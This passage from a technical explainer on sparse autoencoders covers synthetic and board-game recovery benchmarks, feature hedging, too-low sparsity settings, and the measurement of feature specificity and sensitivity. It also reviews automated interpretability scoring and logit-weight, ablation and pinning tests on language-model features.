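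Both models had eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. For each game, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders, each with 4,096 or 8,192 learned features, on the residual stream after the sixth layer. They used two scores, which compared feature activations with facts about the board rather than learned directions with known ones.

Coverage treats each learned feature as a yes-or-no detector that is on when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. Its precision for a given fact is the share of its activations for which the fact is true, and its recall is the share of the fact's occurrences that it detects. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two. Coverage is the best F1 score any single feature achieves for each fact, averaged over all facts.

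Board reconstruction allows several features to contribute to predicting each fact. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every feature with a precision of at least 95% for each fact. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of its features was on, and computed the F1 score for the whole board.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
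|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The very low scores for the random model show that the features depend on what the transformer learned, not only on patterns in the lists of moves. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features are precise but incomplete. For example, a feature for a common opening arrangement would reliably indicate a knight on f3 but would miss knights on f3 in other positions.

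A coverage of about 0.5 doesn't prove that the autoencoder failed. The researchers chose which facts to test, and the model might instead represent whole arrangements of pieces as single features. A dictionary that recovered those features perfectly would still score badly on individual squares. The probes are trained with the right answers, so they show that the information is linearly available but not that the model represents each square separately. The shortfall in reconstruction is harder to explain this way, at least for chess, although it also depends on the rule for combining features.

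### Larger synthetic benchmarks

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic data from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 learned features and the correct average number of active ones, which a researcher studying a real model would not know.

When all the features were equally frequent, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the vectors. Only three of the 3,200 planted directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the BatchTopK dictionary. In a more realistic test with a few common features and many rare ones, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features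 and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features per vector leaves less room for alternative solutions. Ambiguity in the vectors themselves is probably not the main obstacle. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a standard condition for uniqueness based on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, no vector has two exact descriptions with at most m active features each, because subtracting one from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2m directions.

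The pentagon's five directions have a spark of 3, so the condition guarantees uniqueness only for one active feature. Two active features can be ambiguous, since features 1 and 3 together look like feature 2 alone. 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 101, which guarantees uniqueness for up to 50 active features, and the synthetic vectors have about 20. Someone who knew the directions could therefore identify the active features exactly, given unlimited computation and no noise. However, *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the known guarantees apply to exact solutions of the sparse coding problem, which the usual encoder is probably too simple to learn.

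A more powerful encoder doesn't necessarily recover features better. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. The data include correlations between features, and about two thirds of the features form hierarchies in which, say, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. They tested a matching pursuit autoencoder, which picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next. It reconstructed the vectors better than any other design but recovered the planted features poorly. Increasing the overlap between feature directions improved its reconstruction but worsened its recovery, apparently because it was using accidental overlaps to reduce the reconstruction error.

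Matryoshka autoencoders learned the best features, even though they reconstructed their inputs poorly. As detectors of the planted features, the learned features reached an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the true labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. Each dictionary had only 4,096 learned features, a quarter of the number planted, so it could not recover them all perfectly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size deliberately, because dictionaries for large language models are probably too small as well.

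These data sets differ greatly in difficulty. The compressed sensing bound gives a rough measure of this. Ignoring a constant factor, it is k ln(n/k) dimensions for k active features out of n.

| Data | Features planted | Active on average | k ln(n/k) | Dimensions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022 | 512 | 5 | 23 | 256 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 34 | 210 | 768 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | 102 | 100 |

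By this measure, the 2022 trial had about eleven times as many dimensions as it needed, while Korznikov and colleagues worked close to the limit. This may explain much of the difference between their results. Nobody knows how many features a real MLP layer has, so it is unclear where one would fall.

### Features that always occur together

Some planted features cannot be recovered even with plenty of dimensions. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two features only ever occur together, each with intensity 1. The only non-zero activation vector is (1, 1). A single learned feature in the direction (0.707, 0.707) reconstructs it exactly, using one active feature instead of two and an L1 penalty of 1.41 instead of 2.

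Letting the intensities vary doesn't solve the problem. If each lies anywhere between 1 and 2, every activation vector is also a non-negative combination of the directions (2, 1) and (1, 2). These wrong directions give a perfect reconstruction with at most two active features, and their L1 penalty is always about 25% lower than that of the true directions, so training would move away from the true ones.

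Zhao (2026) states in *From Approximation to Emergence* that, without further assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always co-occur. More data of the same kind would not help. Separating the features would require text where only one of them appears, or other information, such as a difference in how the model uses the two directions.

Perfect co-occurrence is rare, but weaker co-occurrence can also make features harder to recover. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents a training algorithm that provably recovers planted features, but the guarantee holds only when their co-occurrence is below a certain threshold.

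### A dictionary that is too small

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has room for only one of two features, it often mixes them instead of representing one correctly and ignoring the other. They call this feature hedging.

Take two perpendicular features, both with intensity 1, and a dictionary with a single direction. The first feature is present alone on 30% of inputs, both are present on 10%, and the second is never present alone. Let the learned direction make an angle θ with the first feature, tilted towards the second. Leaving out the constant vector b and the L1 penalty, the average squared error is

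0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

At θ = 0, the correct direction, the error is 0.1. The error reaches its minimum of 0.07 at tan 2θ = 2/3, where θ is about 17 degrees and the learned direction is about (0.96, 0.29). This tilt adds a small error on the 30% of inputs with one feature, but the improvement on inputs with both more than offsets it. The mixing would barely lower the MMCS, since the cosine similarity with the first feature is still 0.96.

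Chanin and colleagues trained one-feature autoencoders on several versions of this problem:

- When the two features were independent, the learned direction was correct. The second feature showed up in b instead, with a size equal to its average activation.
- When the second feature could occur only with the first, the learned direction included some of the second, and a stronger L1 penalty made no difference.
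- When the features were positively correlated but could each occur alone, mixing occurred under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one.
- When they were negatively correlated, the learned direction included a *negative* amount of the second feature. Since b already supplies the average amount of the second feature, and inputs with the first contain less than that, subtracting some reduces the error. A stronger penalty again made no difference.

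With two learned features instead of one, the autoencoder recovered both correlated features. Hierarchical features are harder to recover, because a dictionary with room for both the general and the specific feature can develop a different fault, feature absorption, in which the general feature stays off on some inputs where the specific one is on. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but makes absorption worse.

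To look for hedging in a real model, Gemma-2-2b, the researchers added 64 features to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old features had been hedging, they should lose the part that the new features represent. The old features' directions changed more along the new features' directions than along random ones at every dictionary size from 128 to 65,536 features, and the effect was strongest in the small dictionaries. In one case, the researchers added a single feature, which came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old feature that lost the most along this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links.

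### The wrong number of active features

A dictionary of the right size can still learn the wrong directions if too few of its features are allowed to be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* on data without superposition, where the planted features were all perpendicular. One experiment used 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 active. A BatchTopK autoencoder set to 11 active features recovered all 50. When set to 18, it still learned many correctly, but when set to 5, it mixed other features into every direction it learned.

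Training favors this mixing because it lowers the reconstruction error. With five active features, the trained dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the true directions had 4.88 under the same limit. In a smaller experiment, the researchers started training from the true directions but set the average number of active features to 1.8 instead of the correct 2, and training moved the dictionary away from the correct solution.

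Their proof uses two perpendicular features of intensity 1 and allows only one active learned feature. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. With the true directions, the autoencoder misses one feature whenever both are present, and the average error is 0.4. Replacing the first direction with a mixture of the two in the ratio 0.6 to 0.4 changes the error to

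0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154

An even better dictionary has one direction for the first feature and another for the sum of the two. Its error is zero, but it has no direction for the second feature by itself.

This is a problem for a standard way of comparing autoencoders, plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features and preferring the design with the lower curve. When few features are active, a perfect dictionary would rank below a faulty one. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes a perfect dictionary and three deliberately damaged ones among the autoencoders it evaluates on synthetic data, so perfect and faulty dictionaries can be compared on other measures too.

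The right number of active features per token is unknown for a real model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes estimating it from the overlap between learned directions. Mixing the same features into many learned directions makes those directions overlap, so the average overlap between pairs should be lowest near the right number. This worked in the toy data. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active features per token, and learned features also detected known concepts best at around 200. Many publicly available dictionaries use fewer than 100. The overlap curve is sometimes nearly flat over a wide range, so it is better for ruling out very low settings than for finding the best one. Starting training with too many active features and gradually reducing the number also helps. An autoencoder that started with too few never fully recovered.

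### From toy data to a transformer

Failures on toy data are more informative than successes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test, because a method that fails on data built so that every feature is a direction is very unlikely to work on a real language model. Such failures also weaken a common defence of sparse autoencoders, which is that their poor results on language models must be due to features that aren't linear.

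Success in these tests supports only the conclusion that if a transformer's activation vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, and the dictionary has roughly the right size and number of active features, then many of the learned directions should be close to the true ones. Toy data can't establish the first condition, because the experimenter builds it into the data. The board-game experiments come closer to establishing it, since those transformers learned their own representations, but the researchers know the facts about the board and not the model's features.

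Even if the conditions hold for a dictionary such as A/1, some of its features deserve more confidence than others. Frequent features that vary fairly independently of others are the most likely to be right. Rare features may be missing, and features that often occur together may be partly merged. Slight merging can be hard to notice because the text that activates a feature most strongly may all fit its main meaning. The merging matters more when someone turns the feature up to change the model's behaviour, since this also adds the unwanted part.

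## Measuring whether a feature has a single meaning

Without a list of a real model's true features, researchers judge a learned feature by the text on which it is active. Suppose someone proposes that a feature represents Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues ask two questions about such a proposal: whether the text is usually Arabic when the feature is active (specificity), and whether the feature is usually active when the text is Arabic (sensitivity). As probabilities, these are

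specificity = P(concept present | feature active)

sensitivity = P(feature active | concept present)

They are the same quantities as precision and recall in the board-game experiments. In medical statistics, "specificity" instead means the share of negative cases that a test correctly leaves out, so a feature that was never active would score 100%.

Low specificity is the usual sign of polysemanticity. The neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean would still have four meanings if it were active on every Korean token, and so perfectly sensitive to Korean. A feature that is active on half of all Arabic tokens and on nothing else has one meaning, although "Arabic script" describes it too broadly. Bricken and colleagues therefore concentrated on specificity. Sensitivity matters more to someone who wants to monitor a model, because an insensitive feature can be inactive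 even when the concept is present.

### The Arabic-script feature

Measuring either quantity requires labels for millions of tokens. Bricken and colleagues chose concepts that a formula can detect, and gave each string of text s the score

score(s) = log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)]

This log-likelihood ratio is positive if the string is more probable in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the brackets equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic), which is easier to estimate because Arabic characters have their own Unicode blocks. The researchers set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string comes from those blocks and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise.

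Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a purely Arabic string has a ratio of about 1/0.0013, or 770, and a score of 6.6, the natural logarithm of that ratio. A string with one non-Arabic character scores about −16. Some tokens are only part of a character, so the researchers sampled real occurrences of these tokens to see how often they belonged to Arabic text. Each token receives the highest score of any string that ends with it, because a feature may respond to the preceding text as well as to the token itself.

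The tested feature, A/1/3450, is active on text in Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and possibly other languages that use Arabic script. Of the tokens on which it is active, 81% are Arabic by this test, about 620 times their share of the training text. The figure is 25% at the weakest activations and 98% at activations above 5.

About three in four of the Arabic feature's weakest activations are on something other than Arabic, but someone who looked only at the strongest examples would miss this. Twenty random examples with activations above 5 would all be Arabic about two times in three. The ratings of SoLU neurons had the same weakness, because they relied on strong activations.

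Some of the apparent errors come from the test. The full stop is outside the Arabic blocks, so the test labels it as foreign even in the middle of an Arabic passage. The feature's direction may also differ slightly from the one the model uses, in which case it would pick up a little of other features and activate weakly on unrelated text. These weak activations affect the model's predictions less than strong ones, and most of the feature's total activation comes from Arabic text.

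The feature's sensitivity is less impressive. In a random sample, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another feature, A/1/3134, was active on exactly those five. Where the tokeniser splits a character in two, A/1/3450 is typically active only on the last part, and A/1/3399 is active on the first. Several features therefore represent Arabic script, and none of them is sensitive to all of it.

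No single neuron matches the Arabic feature. Bricken and colleagues searched for neurons with any Arabic among their 20 strongest examples and found only one, which had 18 examples in English, one in Arabic and one in Cyrillic. The neuron whose activations correlate best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction has coefficients of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative.

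### When a low correlation is the test's fault

Bricken and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the feature's activations and the yes-or-no result of the test over 40 million tokens. For Arabic it is 0.74. Correlation combines specificity and sensitivity in one number. If a feature is simply on or off and both it and the concept are rare,

correlation ≈ √(specificity × sensitivity)

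With a specificity of 0.81, a correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about two thirds. This estimate is rough because real activations vary in strength and the correlation gives strong ones more weight.

The researchers tested three more features in this way. One responds to DNA sequences, one to Hebrew script and one to base64.

| Feature | Correlation with the test | Main sources of disagreement |
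|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 | The test misses sequences with spaces or punctuation; the feature can start a few tokens late |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover "al-" and the first parts of split characters |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | Another feature covers the token that begins most Hebrew characters; the test rejects shared spaces and punctuation; the feature is weakly active on other scripts |
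| Base64 | 0.38 | The test also accepts hexadecimal strings; another feature covers single digits |

The test for DNA models a sequence as random letters from A, T, C and G, so it rejects "TGG AGT" because of the space. In a sample of disagreements between the test and the feature, the feature was right about the DNA in all but two cases. It was also active on the characters that conventionally introduce a sequence, where the model needs to predict DNA next.

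The base64 test has the opposite fault, because it also accepts hexadecimal strings, for which model A's dictionary has a separate feature. The test compares a token's probability in random base64, where each of the 64 permitted characters has a probability of 1/64, with its frequency in ordinary text. If "the" makes up 3% of tokens, it gets a strongly negative score, because its probability as three random base64 characters is only 1 in 262,144. A two-character token that occurs once in a million tokens gets a positive score, because its base64 probability is 1 in 4,096. Hexadecimal strings pass the test because they also consist of rare tokens and use only characters that base64 permits.

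A test that is too broad can give even a perfect feature a low correlation. If only one in seven of the tokens that passed the test were really base64, a feature active on exactly those tokens would have a correlation of √(1/7), or 0.38. Bricken and colleagues do not report the proportion, but they believe the breadth of the test explains most of the low figure.

These four features were chosen because a formula could detect their concepts. Most features, such as one for text about fantasy games, have no comparable formula. The four cases show that a dictionary can contain highly specific features, but they don't show how common such features are.

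### Rating features by hand

To study typical features, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. They divided each unit's activations into 11 equal ranges between zero and its maximum, and sampled text from across them. The rater formed an interpretation of the unit as a whole and then scored individual ranges against it:

- up to 3 points for confidence in the interpretation
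- up to 5 for how well the most active tokens fitted it
- up to 3 for how well the next tokens that the unit makes more likely fitted it
- 1 if some of those next tokens did not fit but had clearly different effect sizes from those that did
- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation was

The maximum score is 14, because a unit whose next tokens all fit the interpretation cannot also earn the single point for separating those that don't. The rater scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A zero means the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron. Stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones, as they had for Arabic.

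The difference is very large, but it rests on the judgement of one rater, Adam Jermyn, who was an author of the paper and had helped to write the rubric. He knew the project so well that he might have recognised features by their appearance, despite the blinding. The rubric also partly measures effects on predictions, so a score of 12 doesn't only reflect when a feature is active.

### Automated scoring

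Rating thousands of features by hand would take too long. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method for neurons in which one language model describes what activates a unit and another tries to predict the unit's activations from the description alone. Cunningham and colleagues applied it to sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M, as follows:

1. They took a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and recorded the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
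2. From the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, they showed five to GPT-4 with the activations marked, and asked it to describe what activates the feature.
3. They gave GPT-3.5 the description and ten other fragments, five with strong activations and five random, and asked it to predict the activation on each token.
4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over these 640 tokens. This is the feature's score.

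Among the first five features in one dictionary, a description that began with the number 5 scored highest, at 0.57. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, parts of names 0.33, and legal terms 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object", which could apply to almost any verb, scored lowest, at −0.11.

Cunningham and colleagues compared 150 learned features with 150 directions from each of four other sources: the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis, and independent component analysis (ICA). Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most, while ICA looks for directions along which the distribution of values is far from a bell curve. The learned features had the highest average scores, by a wide margin in the early layers. The coordinates did no better than random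 directions, as one would expect if the axes of the residual stream are not special.

The advantage shrank in later layers. By layer 4 the features scored about the same as ICA, and in the final layer they were barely better than the alternatives. The autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or late features may be easier to describe by the tokens they predict, which GPT-4 did not see. Results were also mixed for MLP layers, the part of the model that Bricken and colleagues studied. Many features scored better than neurons, but in a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half the features were active enough to score.

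The choice of test text also affects the scores. If half of the fragments are chosen for strong activations, a description can score well just by separating strong activations from zero. When Cunningham and colleagues used only random fragments, all the scores fell substantially, though the learned features still scored higher than the other directions. But a small random sample will contain few or no strong activations of a rare feature.

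Bricken and colleagues covered more of the activation range. Their describing model, Claude 2, saw 49 examples for each feature:

- ten with the strongest activations
- two from each of 12 lower ranges
- five at random
- ten in which the tokens that most activated the feature appeared in other contexts

In a separate conversation, Claude predicted activations for 60 new examples of nine tokens each. In 20 of these, the activating tokens appeared in other contexts, so "the word 'the'" would no longer be a good enough description of a feature that is active on "the" only in text about machine learning. Features scored significantly higher than neurons, in agreement with the ratings by hand.

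This mixture still contains far more activating text than a model normally processes. Bricken and colleagues tried weighting examples by how often they would occur in real text, but almost all the weight then fell on text where the feature was inactive. For a feature active on one token in 100,000, predicting zero everywhere is nearly always right. A description that wrongly applies to one token in 1,000 produces about 100 false alarms for every real activation. The weighted scores of many features fell close to zero, but these scores reflect a feature's rarity as much as whether it has a single meaning.

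Later pipelines often use simpler tests. In detection, a language model reads a feature's description and a passage, then judges whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description. Guessing is right about 50% of the time on either test.

### Descriptions that are too broad

A description can pass these tests and still be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the data never contains "Tom" in any other context, a model will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and that description will get a perfect score. The same study compared its descriptions with exact text patterns, which served as the correct answers, and found that about half were nearly perfect and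 the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

The usual remedy is to test descriptions on harder negative examples. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. "Goodbye Tom" would expose the faulty description, but a random sentence about the weather would not. They also split descriptions into separate components, so that a feature with several meanings doesn't need a single vague label.

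Another method is to write new text from the description and run the model on it. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, labels as web development instructions. Text generated from that label did not activate the feature, but text generated from a narrower description, which named the Dart programming language and some of its common objects, activated it strongly.

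McCann (2026) points out in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that a description can be accurate and still fail to identify its feature. The 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B had only 235 different labels, and 101 features shared the label "plural nouns". Some of this repetition may be harmless, since the features come from two models and 18 layers, and different layers may well represent the same property. But ten features labelled "she" all came from the same place in one model, so a label can be ambiguous even within a single dictionary.

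As a remedy, McCann proposes comparing each feature with others that are active on similar text. For a pair of features, a language model receives one passage that activates only the first and another that activates only the second, and must use the first feature's description to identify the passage that activates it. If "plural nouns" fits both features equally well, the model will be right about half the time. McCann did not run this test on real features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a related check in practice, with up to 50 negative examples per feature in which another feature with a similar direction is active.

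*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats each description of a feature as a hypothesis. How far the feature should generalise depends on the proposed meaning. A feature for a grammatical contrast should generalise to new vocabulary, but a feature for a particular word need not.

### Sensitivity without a description

When a feature stays inactive on text that fits its description, either the description is too broad or the feature is unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this ambiguity by testing features without descriptions. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

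In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most of the features tested did well. But of 1,347 features with automated scores of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. These features appear to have a clear meaning but miss much of the text that expresses it.

The generated passages might have been poor imitations, so human raters compared some of them with the originals without knowing their source. They judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. At least one rater was an author, but the blinding makes the result fairly convincing.

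Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The same trend appeared in smaller dictionaries for Pythia-160M and across seven autoencoder designs. Feature absorption, which also gets worse as dictionaries grow, would lower sensitivity in this way. The averages cover only fairly common features that remain active on short excerpts. These criteria excluded about half of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the largest ones, so the averages may not hold for features that are rare or depend on a long context.

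### Features with no clear pattern

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers examine features from a dictionary of 16,384 for Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, the researchers saw 20 examples spread evenly over four levels of activation, along with descriptions from three language models. They judged 45 to 51% of the features to be well explained. Most of the others, 43 to 46% of the dictionary, seemed to be active on text with no coherent pattern, so a better description would not have helped.

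These percentages are rough. Each researcher gave a final label to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. The classifier's labels agreed poorly with a reference set that one author prepared with help from a language model. The results are much less favourable than the 2023 ratings, but the model, the dictionary and the criteria were all different.

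When Kim and colleagues replaced the researchers with fixed thresholds on automated scores, 58% of the features that the reference set labelled as having no pattern passed as well explained. However, the threshold for passing was lenient, accepting an average score of 0.35 even though guessing gives 0.5. A stricter threshold would presumably have let fewer through.

### High scores for trivial reasons

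A feature that is active on a single word is easy to describe and predict. Its high score is correct because it has a single meaning, but finding it may reveal little about the model. An average score therefore means little without a baseline. Bricken and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on a copy of model A with shuffled weights had a higher median automated score than A/1, because it contained more of these single-word features. Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries with some parts fixed at random scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

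A high score can also come from the way the test is built. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for features of GPT-2 small. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in passages where the feature was active and 3.6 where it was not, because it marked only fairly strong activations in the active passages but also counted weak ones when setting the number of marks for the inactive passages. A rule that used only the number of marks in a passage and the number set for inactive passages was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the descriptions.

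To test whether the language models had relied on the same clue, Chen gave both kinds of passage the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score fell to about 50%, but the one original model that Chen could rerun scored almost the same as before, so it had evidently not been counting marks. Chen also found no proof that the clue had caused features or dictionaries to be ranked in the wrong order.

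Swapping descriptions between features is a more direct check. On new passages cut from ordinary web text, the activations predicted by Jev, a commercial model, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it was given the right description and 0.013 when it was given another feature's. Chen recommends reporting every score beside the best score a rule can achieve without the description.

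## Linking a feature to what the model outputs

A feature can have a clear meaning and still play no part in the model's predictions. More Arabic usually follows Arabic text, so a feature that is active on Arabic would accompany Arabic predictions even if the rest of the model ignored it. Three different claims are possible here, and each needs its own evidence:

- The feature accompanies an output, meaning that the two tend to occur together.
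- The feature promotes the output directly, because the weights that follow it raise that token's score.
- The model needs the feature, because without it the prediction gets worse.

A feature can promote a token without the model needing it, for example if several other features promote the same token.

The tests in this section rely on information that was not used to find the features. Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders only on the MLP layer's activation vectors, without the weights that turn those vectors into next-token scores. The training therefore did not favour directions with sensible effects on the output. If the autoencoders had only learned patterns in the text that the model does not use, the effects of their features should look arbitrary.

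### Logit weights

In models A and B, a fixed chain of matrices leads from a feature to the scores of all possible next tokens. Multiplying the feature's direction dᵢ by these matrices gives its logit weights:

logit weights of feature i = U·N·W·dᵢ

As before, W holds the neurons' output vectors and U is the unembedding. N is a linear approximation of layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean and multiplies by fixed factors, whereas layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation that varies from token to token. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logit weights matter. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's logit weights so that their median is zero.

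Most tokens have logit weights near zero for the Arabic feature, but a small, separate group of Arabic characters and character fragments has much higher weights. The DNA feature's highest weights are all on combinations of nucleotide letters, such as AGT and GCC. By contrast, the neuron whose activations best match the Arabic feature has Russian and Korean tokens among its highest weights.

A feature changes a token's score by its logit weight for that token times its activation. With a weight of 0.5 and an activation of 6, the score rises by 3, which multiplies the token's odds by e³, or about 20. If the token's probability was one in a billion, it rises to about 20 in a billion, which has almost no effect on the prediction. Bricken and colleagues thought logit weights could overstate a feature's role in three ways. Other parts of the model may rule out the promoted tokens whenever the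 feature is active, as in this example, the weights may be too small to matter at the activations that occur, or the approximation N may be poor. Later tests persuaded them that none of these was a serious problem for the features they studied.

Logit weights can also explain puzzling activations. Feature A/0/341 is most active on "the" in mathematical text, but it also activates on adjectives such as "special". It raises the scores of words such as "denominator" and "latter". A noun phrase can continue after "the" or "special", so the feature makes more sense as a predictor of mathematical noun phrases than as a detector of "the". Bricken and colleagues found that they could interpret every feature in their one-layer model both by what activates it and by what it makes more likely.

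### Ablation and pinning

Ablation tests whether a prediction depends on a feature. Bricken and colleagues run the model on a whole passage up to the MLP layer and use the autoencoder to compute the feature's activation fᵢ on each token. They subtract fᵢdᵢ from each token's activation vector and let the model finish its computation. The reconstruction error stays in place, so the only change is the removal of this feature.

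In one short passage, the Arabic feature was active on every token. Ablating it made every token in Arabic script less likely and a full stop more likely. The effects were similar but smaller in examples where the feature was less active, and the only tokens that the feature made less likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. Ablation also suggested that the DNA feature's odd-looking activations on the characters that introduce a sequence are useful, since removing the feature there made the model worse at predicting the DNA that followed.

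A small effect from removing a feature is harder to interpret, because another feature may have the same effect on the output. Suppose two features each add 3 to the score of the correct token, which would have a probability of 0.5 without them. With both features, the probability is 0.998 and the loss is 0.002. Removing either one raises the loss by only 0.046, but removing both raises it by 0.691. The two separate increases add up to less than a seventh of the increase from removing both. This probably matters in practice, since Model A has several Arabic features and three for base64. Shrinkage can also make a feature's effect look smaller, because if the autoencoder understates the feature's activation, subtracting it removes only part of the feature.

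Pinning tests a feature by turning it on where it would normally be off. Bricken and colleagues gave model A the numbers 1 to 10, separated by commas, a prompt with an obvious continuation even for such a weak model. They then fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed activation and sampled text. The output changed to match the feature's interpretation, and they report that this happens with pinned features generally.

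If the model outputs Arabic when an Arabic feature is set to its maximum in a list of numbers, that is good evidence that the feature can cause Arabic output. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths, since the model would hardly ever reach that state by itself.

### Guessing the promoted tokens

These checks rely on a person to decide whether an effect is sensible, but Bricken and colleagues also automated that judgment. They gave Claude a description of each feature, which it had written earlier from text that activated the feature, and a token it had not seen before. Claude then judged whether the feature should make that token more likely to come next. Half of the tokens were among those with the feature's highest logit weights, and half were random.

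Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing. A person's knowledge of the logit weights could have influenced the manual ratings, but not these descriptions, which came only from activations.

The lower score for neurons could mean that a neuron promotes an incoherent mixture of tokens, or that it promotes a coherent set that its description fails to capture. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of the second case, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" for two unrelated facts, although the automated description of its activations never mentions the name. The test measures how well a description of the input predicts the output, so a low score does not show that the output is incoherent.

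### Features linked through generated text

When a model generates text, each token it produces becomes part of its next input. One feature can therefore activate another through the tokens it makes more likely, even without any connection between them inside the network. Bricken and colleagues compare systems of features linked this way to finite state automata, machines that move between a limited number of states according to fixed rules.

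Two features in A/0, the smallest of the dictionaries, can together help the model produce a variable name such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Feature A/0/207 is active on text in capitals, and A/0/358 is active on underscores. After "ARRAY", A/0/207 makes an underscore more likely. If the model produces one, A/0/358 becomes active and makes text in capitals more likely. If "MAX" comes next, A/0/207 is active again. The two can alternate in this way until the model produces something else.

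In the simplest system, a single base64 feature makes further base64 tokens more likely, and those tokens activate the feature again. Tamil needs two features, because the tokeniser usually splits a Tamil character into a first part, which roughly identifies the script, and a second part, which identifies the character. In a larger dictionary, a sequence of features appears to reproduce part of the legal phrase "MERCHANTABILITY or FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE", which probably appeared many times in the model's training data as part of software licences.

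The model was trained only to predict existing text, and these features fit together because that text has regular patterns. Each link between them is probabilistic, since the model may sample a different token. The descriptions also get complicated quickly. The four-feature system for HTML in A/0 does not cover what happens after a token such as "href", and larger dictionaries split each of these features into several.

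Because of these loops, a long passage of Arabic makes the pinned feature's own effect look larger than it is. Once the feature has caused the model to produce one Arabic token, that token can activate other Arabic features in the normal way.

### Changing a name in a deeper model

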